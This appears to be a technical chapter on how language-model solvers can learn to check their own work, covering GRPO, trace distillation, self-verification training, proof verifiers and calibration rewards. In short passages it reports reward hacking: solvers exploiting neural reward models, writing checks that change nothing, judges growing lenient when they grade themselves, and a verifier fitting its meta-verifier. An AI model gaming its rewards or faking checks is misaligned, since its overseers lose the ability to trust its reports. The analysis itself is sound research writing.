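When the verifier accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and the fit is exact, the new solver's probability for each token equals the old solver's probability times a ratio. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* gives this ratio as the old solver's chance of finishing correctly after the token, divided by its chance just before. Suppose the old solver has a 30% chance of finishing correctly. If a sound factorization would raise that to 60%, the new solver is twice as likely as the old one to write it. If a false step would lower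 the chance to 10%, the new solver is a third as likely to write it.

Multiplying the old solver's initial 30% chance of success by these ratios, from the start of the solution up to any point, gives the old solver's chance of success from that point. In the exact case, the new solver succeeds every time. The new solver has no obvious access to the old solver's chance, because computing it requires the old solver's probabilities, and a solver in use has only its own weights and the text in front of it. The network might compute something similar internally to choose its steps, but the equation doesn't establish that it does, since a solver could satisfy it perfectly with only a learned preference for some steps over others.

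The equations hold at the exact optimum, but trained solvers are usually some way from it, as Singh and colleagues' models were. A ratio computed from such a solver also reflects other changes from training, such as length or style. Preference pairs add another error. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the ratio of best-of-n to ordinary probabilities preserves the verifier's ranking, and that a reward model trained on pairs recovers this ratio if the losing answer comes from a separate draw. In practice, both answers usually come from the same batch of candidates, so the recovery is inexact, though they also proved that the error shrinks as *n* grows.

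Even at the optimum, a reader recovers what the verifier rewarded, including mistakes like the extra roots in the earlier example.

### Training on the search itself

To learn how to search, a solver needs training text that contains a search. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that ordinary solutions leave the search out. Their example is the windmill problem, a geometry problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution fits in a few sentences and uses no advanced mathematics, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard methods that failed. Solutions are easy to find online, but explanations of why the standard methods fail are rare, so a model trained on published solutions learns from the result of the search but not from the failed attempts.

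Xiang and colleagues propose training on *linearized* searches. A program explores many lines of reasoning, and developers write out the whole search as one text, including the dead ends and the returns to earlier steps. The model trains on these texts and then goes through reinforcement learning. Stream of Search, a 2024 project, had already trained a small model on written-out searches for a number puzzle. As evidence that one model can carry out a search, Xiang and colleagues cite behavior in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 that is consistent with searching in text. This behavior is suggestive, but it does not show that training on search traces produced it.

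*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training on traces with training on answers. Each solver translates a problem into logical formulas and sends them to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The solver then reads the result, repairs its formulas if necessary, and ends the attempt with a "finish" command.

To make training data, the researchers had a larger model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, attempt each problem at least three times with Z3. They accepted an attempt only if it ended in the right answer and included a working, nontrivial call to Z3 that reflected the actual problem. Of 14,307 attempts, 10,785 qualified. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights on these attempts, then trained the models further on pairs of accepted and weaker attempts. This method filters attempts, as in the previous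 section, but the attempts come from another model and each one records a whole exchange with a verifier.

For the comparison, they trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on the same kind of data and tested them on five difficult problem sets, with four attempts at each problem.

| Fine-tuning data | Average accuracy | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 40.7% | 65.4% | 12.6% |
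| Full traces | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |

Training on traces helped most with consistency. Part of the difference may be that the answer-only model became less likely to call Z3, since its training examples contained no calls. The table therefore doesn't isolate the value of training on a search, but it does rule out the possibility that the model improved just from training on correct answers.

On a broader test of 37 benchmarks, the full training, including the pairs, made one attempt by the 4-billion-parameter model about as accurate as best-of-4 with a perfect verifier. Before training, at least one of the model's four attempts was right on 97.0% of problems, which is the score a perfect verifier would achieve by choosing among them. After training, a single attempt was right 97.0% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model gained much less, rising from 99.1% to 99.5%, because it had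 little room to improve.

Yet the solver still relied on an outside program, Z3, to work out the results of its tests. During fine-tuning, Ganguly and colleagues *masked* Z3's replies, meaning that the model read them but training did not teach it to predict them. The model learned to write tests and respond to the results. Calls per attempt fell from 4.10 to 2.52, mostly because the model wrote fewer broken programs rather than because it did more of Z3's work itself. The share of calls that returned an error fell from 41% to 19%, while calls that ran without an error fell only from about 2.4 to 2.0 per attempt.

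The solver took over more of the controller's work and decides when it has enough evidence to finish, subject to a limit of ten rounds. The filter selected for this ability, since many of the attempts it rejected on one set of law-school logic problems kept calling Z3 and never finished.

Masking matters more when the trace comes from several models. Suppose one model proposes answers, another criticizes them and a third decides when to stop, and developers train a single model on the full transcript. The new model learns to write the critic's lines itself and can run alone, unless developers mask those lines, in which case it still needs a critic. Even without masking, it may not learn to find errors, because it may learn to write the critic's approvals without examining the answers, as with the closing checks in filtered solutions.

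### When distillation pays for itself

Best-of-n makes *n* attempts per query, while a distilled solver makes one. If distillation takes as much compute as *T* attempts, the distilled solver uses less total compute after *T* ÷ (*n* − 1) queries.

J-BOND gives a rough value for *T*. It draws three attempts per prompt and trains on two of them, and training on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. The anchor also has to compute the probability of the solver's attempt. The total is about as much arithmetic as generating ten attempts. If training runs for, say, 5,000 steps with 128 prompts each, *T* is 6.4 million attempts, and distillation uses less computation than best-of-8 after about 914,000 queries. Generation is slower in practice than its share of the arithmetic suggests, and counting only the sampled attempts lowers the figure to about 274,000. A popular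 service could reach either number within days, but a research group with a few thousand problems would do better to run best-of-8.

Sequent-Prover reports enough data to estimate how many problems the trained model must attempt before the tokens it saves match the computation spent on the project. On 180 held-out problems, four attempts by the original 4-billion model used 110,900 tokens per problem and included a right answer 84.8% of the time. One attempt by the trained model used 16,700 tokens per problem, 94,200 fewer, and was right 86.9% of the time. The whole project, including all three model sizes and early trials, took about 1,000 hours of processor time. If a processor generates 2,000 tokens a second with the small model, it could generate 7.2 billion tokens in that time, and the trained model would save that many after about 76,000 problems. Training the small model alone would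 have taken less processor time.

Running several attempts remains useful after distillation. With four attempts, the trained model found a correct answer to 94.8% of the same problems, but the system needs an outside verifier to pick it out. An outside controller can also use one attempt on an easy problem and sixty-four on a hard one, whereas a solver distilled from best-of-8 has the same *n* built in for every problem.

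The break-even point also holds only if the verifier stays the same. Each time developers correct a fault in it, the distilled solver needs another round of training, and the count toward break-even starts again.

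## Whether outcome-based reinforcement learning teaches a solver to check itself

Filtering discards attempts in which a solver approves its own wrong answer, but reinforcement learning with an outcome reward trains on them too. The update makes the whole attempt less probable, including the mistaken approval. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to teach real checking.

### How one reward reaches every token

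A common training method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The solver writes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives a reward, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO converts the rewards into *advantages*:

advantage = (reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Each update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, up to a limit. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem.

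Now suppose 8 of the 16 attempts contain a check. Of those 8, 3 are right, compared with 1 of the 8 without a check. The advantages sum to +2.3 for the attempts with a check and −2.3 for the others. The update therefore makes checking more likely, even though the reward depends only on final answers.

The attempts with checks may have been better before the checks began. A single group can't rule this out, but the coincidence cancels out over many groups. Consider the attempts that share a partial solution, after which some check their work and others go straight to an answer. Let *f* be the share that check, and *d* the difference in success rate between those that check and those that don't. The average push toward checking is proportional to

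*f* × (1 − *f*) × *d*

If the partial solution is already sound and attempts with and without the check succeed equally often, *d* is zero, so appearing in right answers does not make the check more common on average. In practice, a solver rarely writes exactly the same partial solution twice, so the check's gains and losses cancel slowly, and useless checks can become more or less common by chance before they do.

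The push toward checking also depends on how often the solver checks at the start. It is about 25 times weaker when 1% of attempts contain a check than when half do. As with filtering, a solver that never writes a check gets no push toward one.

### When a check pays

Whether *d* is positive depends on what the solver does after checking. Suppose it reaches an answer, tests it, and either keeps it or revises it. Let *p* be the chance that the first answer is right. The solver revises a wrong answer with probability *s* and a right answer with probability *a*. A revised answer is right with probability *q* if the first answer was wrong, and *q′* if it was right.

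Checking rescues a wrong answer in (1 − *p*) × *s* × *q* of attempts, and spoils a right one in *p* × *a* × (1 − *q′*) of them. An outcome reward therefore reinforces check-and-revise only if

(1 − *p*) × *s* × *q* > *p* × *a* × (1 − *q′*)

Suppose a solver has *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.4 and *q′* = 0.7. If it revises 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, checking corrects 8% of attempts and turns 1.8% from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by 6.2 percentage points. If it revises 30% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, checking corrects 4.8% and turns 5.4% from right to wrong, so accuracy falls by 0.6 points. The table gives the change in accuracy for the same two checks at other levels of first-try accuracy.

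| First-try accuracy | Revises 50% of wrong answers, 10% of right ones | Revises 30% of both |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +13.1 points | +5.7 points |
| 60% | +6.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +1.6 | −4.8 |
| 90% | −0.7 | −6.9 |

On hard problems, even indiscriminate revision raises accuracy, because most of the answers it changes are wrong. As the solver improves, a check has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones to remain useful. The more careful check in the table stops raising accuracy once first-try accuracy passes about 87%, so training could strengthen it at first and later weaken it. This assumes that *q* and *q′* stay fixed, although a better solver would probably also revise better. If a revision is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success as the original, so that *q* and *q′* both equal *p*, the condition reduces to *s* > *a* at every level of accuracy, and a check must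 discriminate to be useful even on hard problems.

A check that never leads to a revision has *s* = *a* = 0 and does not change the answer, so an outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages it unless the extra tokens push the attempt past its length limit.

The condition also creates some pressure toward a self-model. Suppose half the problems are of a kind the solver gets right 95% of the time on the first try, and half are of a kind it gets right 50% of the time. The careful check lowers accuracy by 1.9 points on the easier kind and raises it by 8.5 on the harder kind. Checking everything raises overall accuracy by 3.3 points, while checking only the harder kind raises it by about 4.3. Checking selectively requires a small self-model, but it adds only about one point of reward over checking everything.

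*Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for a verifier outside the solver. In its system, one model solves mathematics problems that include images, and a second model comments after each step. The paper's inequality is the special case in which the solver always fixes an error that the verifier catches (*q* = 1) and always turns a right step into a wrong one when the verifier rejects it (*q′* = 0). Under those assumptions, if 5% of steps are wrong and the verifier catches half of them, checking improves accuracy only if the verifier rejects fewer than about 2.6% of the right steps.

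Adding a verifier can lower a solver's accuracy on some problems and raise it on others. When Sun and colleagues paired an untrained 8-billion-parameter solver with an untrained verifier of the same size, accuracy fell from 46.8% to 45.7% on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, but rose from 64.1% to 69.8% on the algebra part of another set, MathVista.

### Evidence that checking emerges

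The best-known evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described a solver called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO from a base model, one trained only to predict text, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The solver was rewarded for a correct final answer, which a program compared with the answer key or tested by running code, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Nothing in the reward assessed the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that solvers learn to exploit them in long training runs.

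R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at 32 problems. Its answers also grew much longer. DeepSeek counted ten words that tend to appear when a model reconsiders its work, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after update 8,000.

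DeepSeek's paper highlights a solver's attempt at an equation with nested square roots. The solver squares both sides, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek printed only the start of the second attempt, which repeats the first squaring, so the example shows the solver going back over its work but doesn't show it finding an error.

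Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied why the same training works for some models and not others. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two three-billion-parameter base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 updates with the same reinforcement learning method. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

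The researchers used another language model to look for four behaviors in the solvers' outputs: verification, backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout training.

To test whether the behaviors caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed these behaviors. They fine-tuned Llama on the solutions and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. They also ran two controls, replacing the reasoning with an empty section or with filler of the same length. Llama stayed at 30–35% in both, so extra text alone did not help. Solutions that displayed the behaviors but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

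The last result complements STaR, in which Zelikman and colleagues found that right answers with wrong reasoning made the trained models worse. In the Countdown experiment, fine-tuning only had to supply the behaviors, and the outcome reward could then reinforce those that led to right answers. When Llama began with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backward.

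Countdown is unusually well suited to developing self-checking. The solver only has to calculate an expression and compare the result with the target, so it can detect almost every wrong answer and should rarely reject a right one. In the reinforcement condition, this means *s* can be close to 1 and *a* close to 0. Checking a competition mathematics answer, by contrast, is often nearly as hard as finding it.

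### Checks from the base model, and checks that do nothing

The same experiments weaken the idea that reinforcement learning creates checking from nothing. Gandhi and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama-3.2-3B. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that already appear in successful attempts. This is consistent with the point that training does not reinforce a check that no attempt contains. They cite a 2025 pilot study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, which raises a similar doubt.

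The difference could come from the text the models were trained on before reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents of mathematical web text and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. They then selected documents with many examples of the four behaviors, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, this version of Llama performed about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on the same amount of text with few of the behaviors improved little.

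The solver seems to take over the verifier's work by making more use of checks it could already write. Reinforcement learning can still make a large practical difference by turning a rare behavior into a routine one, and Qwen's accuracy rose a great deal.

A harder problem for the emergence claim is that a solver can write a check without using it. DeepSeek's word counts show that R1-Zero wrote more checking words, but not how often a check changed an answer or whether the change improved it. The list also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses, and longer answers contain more of every word. Some of the spike in "wait" may come from the higher length limit, which DeepSeek doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point.

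*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites later analyses that found that most of these apparent checks are "fake verification" and have little effect on the final answer. Such checks can survive training because an outcome reward does not penalize them if they do no harm.

Counting words can also miss real checks. Early in training, the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues studied wrote out its checks, such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations until one hit the target, without commenting on the failures. It was still comparing each result with the target, since it stopped when one matched, but a count of words like "wrong" and "check" would have fallen.

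### Training to solve and training to judge

Chen and colleagues measured checking directly by asking solvers to judge whether a solution was right. They used three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each for 1,000 updates on the same mathematics problems, using GRPO with groups of eight.

One version of the solver trained to solve problems in the usual way, with a reward for each right answer. The other earned rewards only for judging solutions correctly. At each training step, it wrote solutions to a batch of problems, and a program used the answer key to label them right or wrong. The researchers removed malformed solutions and problems on which every attempt had failed, then chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from a variety of problems. The solver then received a problem with one of its own solutions and earned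 a reward if its verdict matched the label.

The equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers matter because a solver that is right 80% of the time could otherwise collect 80% of the reward by approving everything. The outside labels matter too, because *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, reports that a solver becomes too lenient when its own judgments determine its reward, unless developers stabilize the training.

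Chen and colleagues tested the models by having them judge solutions from a different model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The table shows how often the tested models judged correctly.

| Size of model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
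| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve left the smallest model slightly worse than a coin flip at judging and made the 3-billion model a worse judge than before. Training to judge helped at every size. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving does not bring better checking, and their results for the two smaller models support this. The largest model's results fit the conclusion poorly, because training to solve improved its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge. Since the difference nearly disappears in the largest model, and they tested none above 7 billion parameters, the conclusion may not hold for the much larger solvers in commercial use.

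The test also differs from self-checking because the solutions came from another model. A solver could learn to spot its own typical mistakes without getting better at spotting another model's. But the researchers tracked how well the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions during training, and again found that training it to solve problems brought no matching improvement in judging.

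Their experiment with planted errors came closest to measuring self-checking in action. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the opening steps of the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, and each version of the model then continued from those steps. The version trained to judge recovered much more often than the others, while the version trained to solve did only slightly better than the untrained model. Because every opening contained an error, the solver had to notice and repair it to succeed, which corresponds to *s* × *q* in the reinforcement condition. The experiment can't measure *a*, the rate of false alarms, because the solver never started from a correct opening.

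Training to judge also improved solving. The table below gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The last column is for a version that alternated between training to solve and training to judge.

| Size of model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

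These figures compare training methods but don't include the models' scores before training. A separate test provides that comparison for the smallest model. Chen and colleagues took the most common answer among several attempts at each problem. On MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, the untrained model scored 52.2% and the version trained to judge answers scored 55.2%. On a set of Olympiad problems, the scores were 22.4% and 25.8%. So a solver can improve at solving problems without being rewarded for solving them correctly. One plausible reason is that the surest way to judge a mathematics answer is often to solve the problem again and compare, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards some problem-solving skills.

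In the same test, adding the judging-trained model's own verdicts to the vote between answers raised its score by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on the Olympiad set. For the version trained to solve, adding its own verdicts lowered the score by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 2.2 on a third set, Minerva, and raised it by 0.2 on the Olympiad set. A developer who replaced the outside verifier with this small solver's verdicts after ordinary outcome training would have gained almost nothing from them.

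### Judging the answer and judging the reasoning

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares how well a solver judges its own attempt when it sees only the final answer and when it also reads the full reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 14 million examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train separate versions for mathematics, coding, science, following instructions, and using software tools. They also trained one version on all five at once, and combined the separate versions in two ways.

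Across the models, better solvers tended to be better at judging from the answer alone (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging from the full reasoning (−0.53). The average score for judging from the answer was 71.8 before reinforcement learning and rose in every later model, to between 73.9 and 80.6. The average for judging from the reasoning started at 83.3 and fell in every later model except the one trained on tools, where it rose to 91.1. It fell to 58.1 in the model trained on all five kinds of task.

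The correlations compare nine finished models rather than follow one model through training. The negative correlation also depends heavily on a single model. Recalculating it from the published scores gives about −0.5 for all nine models, but only about −0.35 without the model trained on everything.

Part of the improvement in judging from the answer may come simply from the solver being right more often. A judge that approves every attempt is correct whenever the solver is right, so its score rises as the solver improves. On the 2024 high-school competition, the model before reinforcement learning was right 56.0% of the time and scored 72.9 when judging from its answers. After training in mathematics, it was right 77.7% of the time and scored 81.2. If these scores are the share of correct verdicts, its lead over a judge that approves everything shrank from 16.9 points to 3.5. Chen and colleagues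 avoided this problem by giving every version the same set of solutions to judge.

Scores for judging from the reasoning did not decline evenly across subjects. Training in mathematics slightly raised the model's score on the mathematics competition, from 91.8 to 93.8, but lowered its score on science questions from 73.4 to 56.2. The model trained on everything fell furthest on following instructions, from 72.3 to 27.5. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes poor scores on such tasks to reasoning that states a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points. The judge approves the plan and misses that the output doesn't follow it. Access to the reasoning can therefore make a check worse when the error is in the output.

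The model trained on tools practiced over several turns, calling a tool, reading the result, and then choosing its next step. The researchers suggest that this taught it to monitor its progress, although only one model in the comparison had this training alone. If they are right, a solver may learn more about checking from seeing the results of its actions during an attempt than from a single reward at the end.

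Sun and colleagues tested whether a solver becomes a better verifier as it learns to solve. They saved copies of their solver during reinforcement learning and used each copy as the outside verifier. With the copy from before training, the system solved 49.6% of MathVerse problems. With copies from updates 60, 120, 180 and 240, it solved 46.9%, 49.5%, 48.6% and 49.4%. With a verifier they had fine-tuned on 2,792 dialogues about errors and corrections, it solved 51.1%. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, accuracy was 69.6% with the original copy, 67.2% with the copy from update 240, and 72.1% with the fine-tuned verifier.

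These figures are the accuracy of the solver and verifier together, so they measure checking only indirectly. A verifier also commented on the solver's steps throughout training, so the solver could earn its reward by responding to those comments and had less need to find errors itself. Its failure to become a better verifier is therefore weaker evidence about solvers that train alone.

### What would reconcile the results

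These findings are compatible if outcome rewards teach checking only where a solver already does some of it and its checks are reliable enough to increase its reward. Qwen meets both conditions on Countdown. In competition mathematics, a small model may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so training improves its first attempts but barely changes its checking. A larger model may start with better checks, which would explain why training to solve problems helped Chen and colleagues' largest model judge answers. That explanation rests on only three model sizes.

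The studies also measured different abilities. Some tested whether a solver could judge a complete solution on request, and others tested whether it noticed errors while writing one. A solver could improve at either ability without improving at the other. Neither kind of test measures everything that determines whether checking is worthwhile.

To measure those numbers directly, researchers could take copies of a solver from several points in training and record the first complete answer in each attempt. The share of first answers that are right is *p*. Researchers could then let the attempts continue and record every change of answer to get *s*, *a*, *q* and *q′*. In a control condition, they would make the solver stop at its first answer. For a solver like the later Qwen, which tests candidates without comment, they would have to count each candidate as an answer.

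Suppose a solver's final accuracy rises from 60% to 75% during training. If its first answers improve by the same amount and revisions add nothing, it has learned a preference, even if it often writes "wait". If first answers stay at 60% and revisions add the other 15 points, it has learned to check itself. A mixture is more likely, and the balance could change during training as first answers improve and leave fewer errors to find.

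## Training a solver to verify its answers and state its confidence

Developers can train a solver to judge answers as a separate task instead of waiting for checking to emerge from an outcome reward. Chen and colleagues found that this can also make the solver better at solving problems. Several teams have merged solver and verifier in this way, but most kept an external check during training to decide whether the solver's judgments were right.

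### A verifier for proofs

An outcome reward works when a program can compare an answer with a key, but a proof has no short answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, also found the weakness described in the last section. When they asked a solver to write a proof and then assess it, the solver tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The solver could repair the flaws once the verifier pointed them out.

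The DeepSeek researchers built the verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had an earlier DeepSeek model write the proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. They used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a language model to list the problems in a proof and predict its grade. The reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' grade and *s′* is the predicted grade.

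Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 earns full marks even if none of the faults it lists exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the analyses as well, and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those grades. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score and trained the verifier further. The meta-verifier's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted grades as accurately as before. Because the verifier was trained to raise this score, some of the rise may reflect it learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

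The researchers also trained the verifier on the meta-verifier's task, so that one model could check both proofs and criticisms of proofs.

### A reward for admitting mistakes

Next they trained the solver. It writes a proof, then an assessment of that proof in the verifier's format, ending with a grade *s′* for its own work. The separate verifier gives the proof a grade *s* and the self-assessment a quality score *m*. If the output follows the required format, the reward is

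*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*

The table shows the reward for a proof that is either fully right or fatally flawed, assuming an accurate self-assessment gets the top quality score.

| | Solver grades its proof 1 | Solver grades its proof 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is right | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Proof is flawed | 0 | 0.24 |

This reward gives the solver 0.24 for finding a flaw it can't fix, while an ordinary outcome reward would give it nothing, so training reinforces detection even where repair fails. Repairing the flaw earns far more, and the solver gains nothing by deliberately writing a bad proof and reporting that it is wrong. An honest attempt with probability *p* of being right earns 0.24 + 0.52*p* on average if the solver grades it 0, which is at least the 0.24 for a deliberate failure.

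If a proof has probability *p* of being right, grading it 1 earns an average reward of *p*, which is more than grading it 0 earns only when *p* is above one half. The best self-grade is therefore 1 whether the proof has a 60% or a 95% chance of being right. This reward trains the solver to judge whether its proof is right, but not to estimate that probability precisely.

### Which checks stay separate

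While the solver trains, a separate model with its own weights grades the solver's proof and self-assessment, so the solver can raise its reward only through what it writes. The two models are still closely related, because in each iteration Shao and colleagues train the verifier first and then start the solver from a copy of it. From the second iteration on, they start the verifier from a model fine-tuned on selected outputs from both tasks.

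As the solver improves, its errors get subtler and the verifier needs new graded proofs to learn from. To label these automatically, the verifier analyzes each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verifications vote on whether the fault is real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade are confirmed by the vote, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis finds a real fault, it gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

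After training, the final solver does all the proving and checking. For the hardest problems, the researchers ran it inside a large search, which starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. The search keeps the 64 best proofs, and the solver rewrites them in response to selected analyses, mainly those that report faults. This continues for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 analyses. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90.

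The solver had learned to verify its own proofs, but the controller was still ordinary software outside it. In a smaller test, the solver also helped decide when to stop. The software returned each proof to the solver with its self-assessment until the solver gave itself a 1 or had used eight attempts. The researchers' own verifier rated the proofs higher as the limit on attempts rose. The researchers did not compare the solver with one trained without the self-assessment term, so it is unclear from the contest results how much that term contributed.

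### Solving and judging in one update

Where an answer key exists, it labels the solver's training attempts as right or wrong, and those labels can also teach the solver to judge solutions. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RL^V. After each batch of attempts, RL^V shows the model its solutions again with the question "Is this solution correct?" and trains it to predict "Yes" or "No" according to the key. The training objective adds this prediction task, weighted by λ, to the usual reinforcement learning. In use, the model writes many solutions, and each is scored by the model's probability of answering "Yes". RL^V then adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

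A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 4% higher on MATH500, with 512 attempts per problem, than one trained only to solve and then prompted to judge its own solutions. It needed up to 32 times fewer attempts to match that model. Its advantage was more than 10% on graduate-level physics questions, although all the training problems were in math.

Training a model to judge answers as well as solve problems can make it worse at solving. When Sareen and colleagues used GRPO and raised λ, the model's judging accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance on their balanced test, to about 80%, but its solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others, judging improved as much, and solving was most accurate around λ = 1. It isn't clear why the two methods differ so much.

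In a further test, the trained model judged solutions written by the original, untrained model. Weighting each solution's vote by the trained model's score beat a plain majority vote by 5%, even though the trained model had learned to judge using solutions from a much stronger solver. Much of what it learned therefore seems to be about solutions in general, which requires no self-model.

In *Trust, But Verify* (2025), Liu, Liang and colleagues had the solver write out its criticism instead of answering yes or no. Their method, RISE, adds 128 judging prompts to each batch of 1,024 problems. For each judging prompt, the solver criticizes a solution it has just written and predicts the score a rule-based checker gave that solution. The checker's scores determine the reward for both solving and judging, and a single update trains the solver on both tasks.

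When a 1.5-billion-parameter solver was trained only to solve problems, it correctly predicted the checker's score for 26.8% of its own solutions. RISE raised this to 74.5%. The figure probably overstates how well the solver can detect errors, because a judge that rejects everything scores well on a benchmark where most attempts fail, and the improvement was especially large on the hardest benchmarks. A more practical test is to use the judgments to help choose among four attempts. Doing so beat a plain majority vote by 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

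### Asking for a probability

All of these methods train the solver to give a verdict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained it to state a probability. In their method, *RLCR*, the solver reasons, gives an answer, analyzes its uncertainty, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If the outcome *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

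*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The penalty (*q* − *c*)² is the *Brier score*, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. Suppose the answer has a true chance *p* of being right. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The solver's choice of *q* affects only the squared term (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A solver with a 30% chance of being right has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.3 and 0.57 if it states 0.9. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*, and it directly rewards the solver for accurately estimating its chance of success.

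It also rewards confidence estimates that follow the solver's chance of being right on each problem. Suppose a solver has a 90% chance of being right on each problem in one half of a set and a 10% chance on each problem in the other half. If it always states 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated on average, and its average penalty is 0.25. If it states 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, its average penalty falls to 0.09.

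The solver could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, but its reward would be 0. An honest answer with probability *p* of being right, stated with accurate confidence, earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, which is never less than 0 and is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues point out that not every proper scoring rule favors the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic rule, which penalizes a confident mistake without limit, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − log 2, or about −0.19, which is less than the 0 earned by the deliberately wrong answer.

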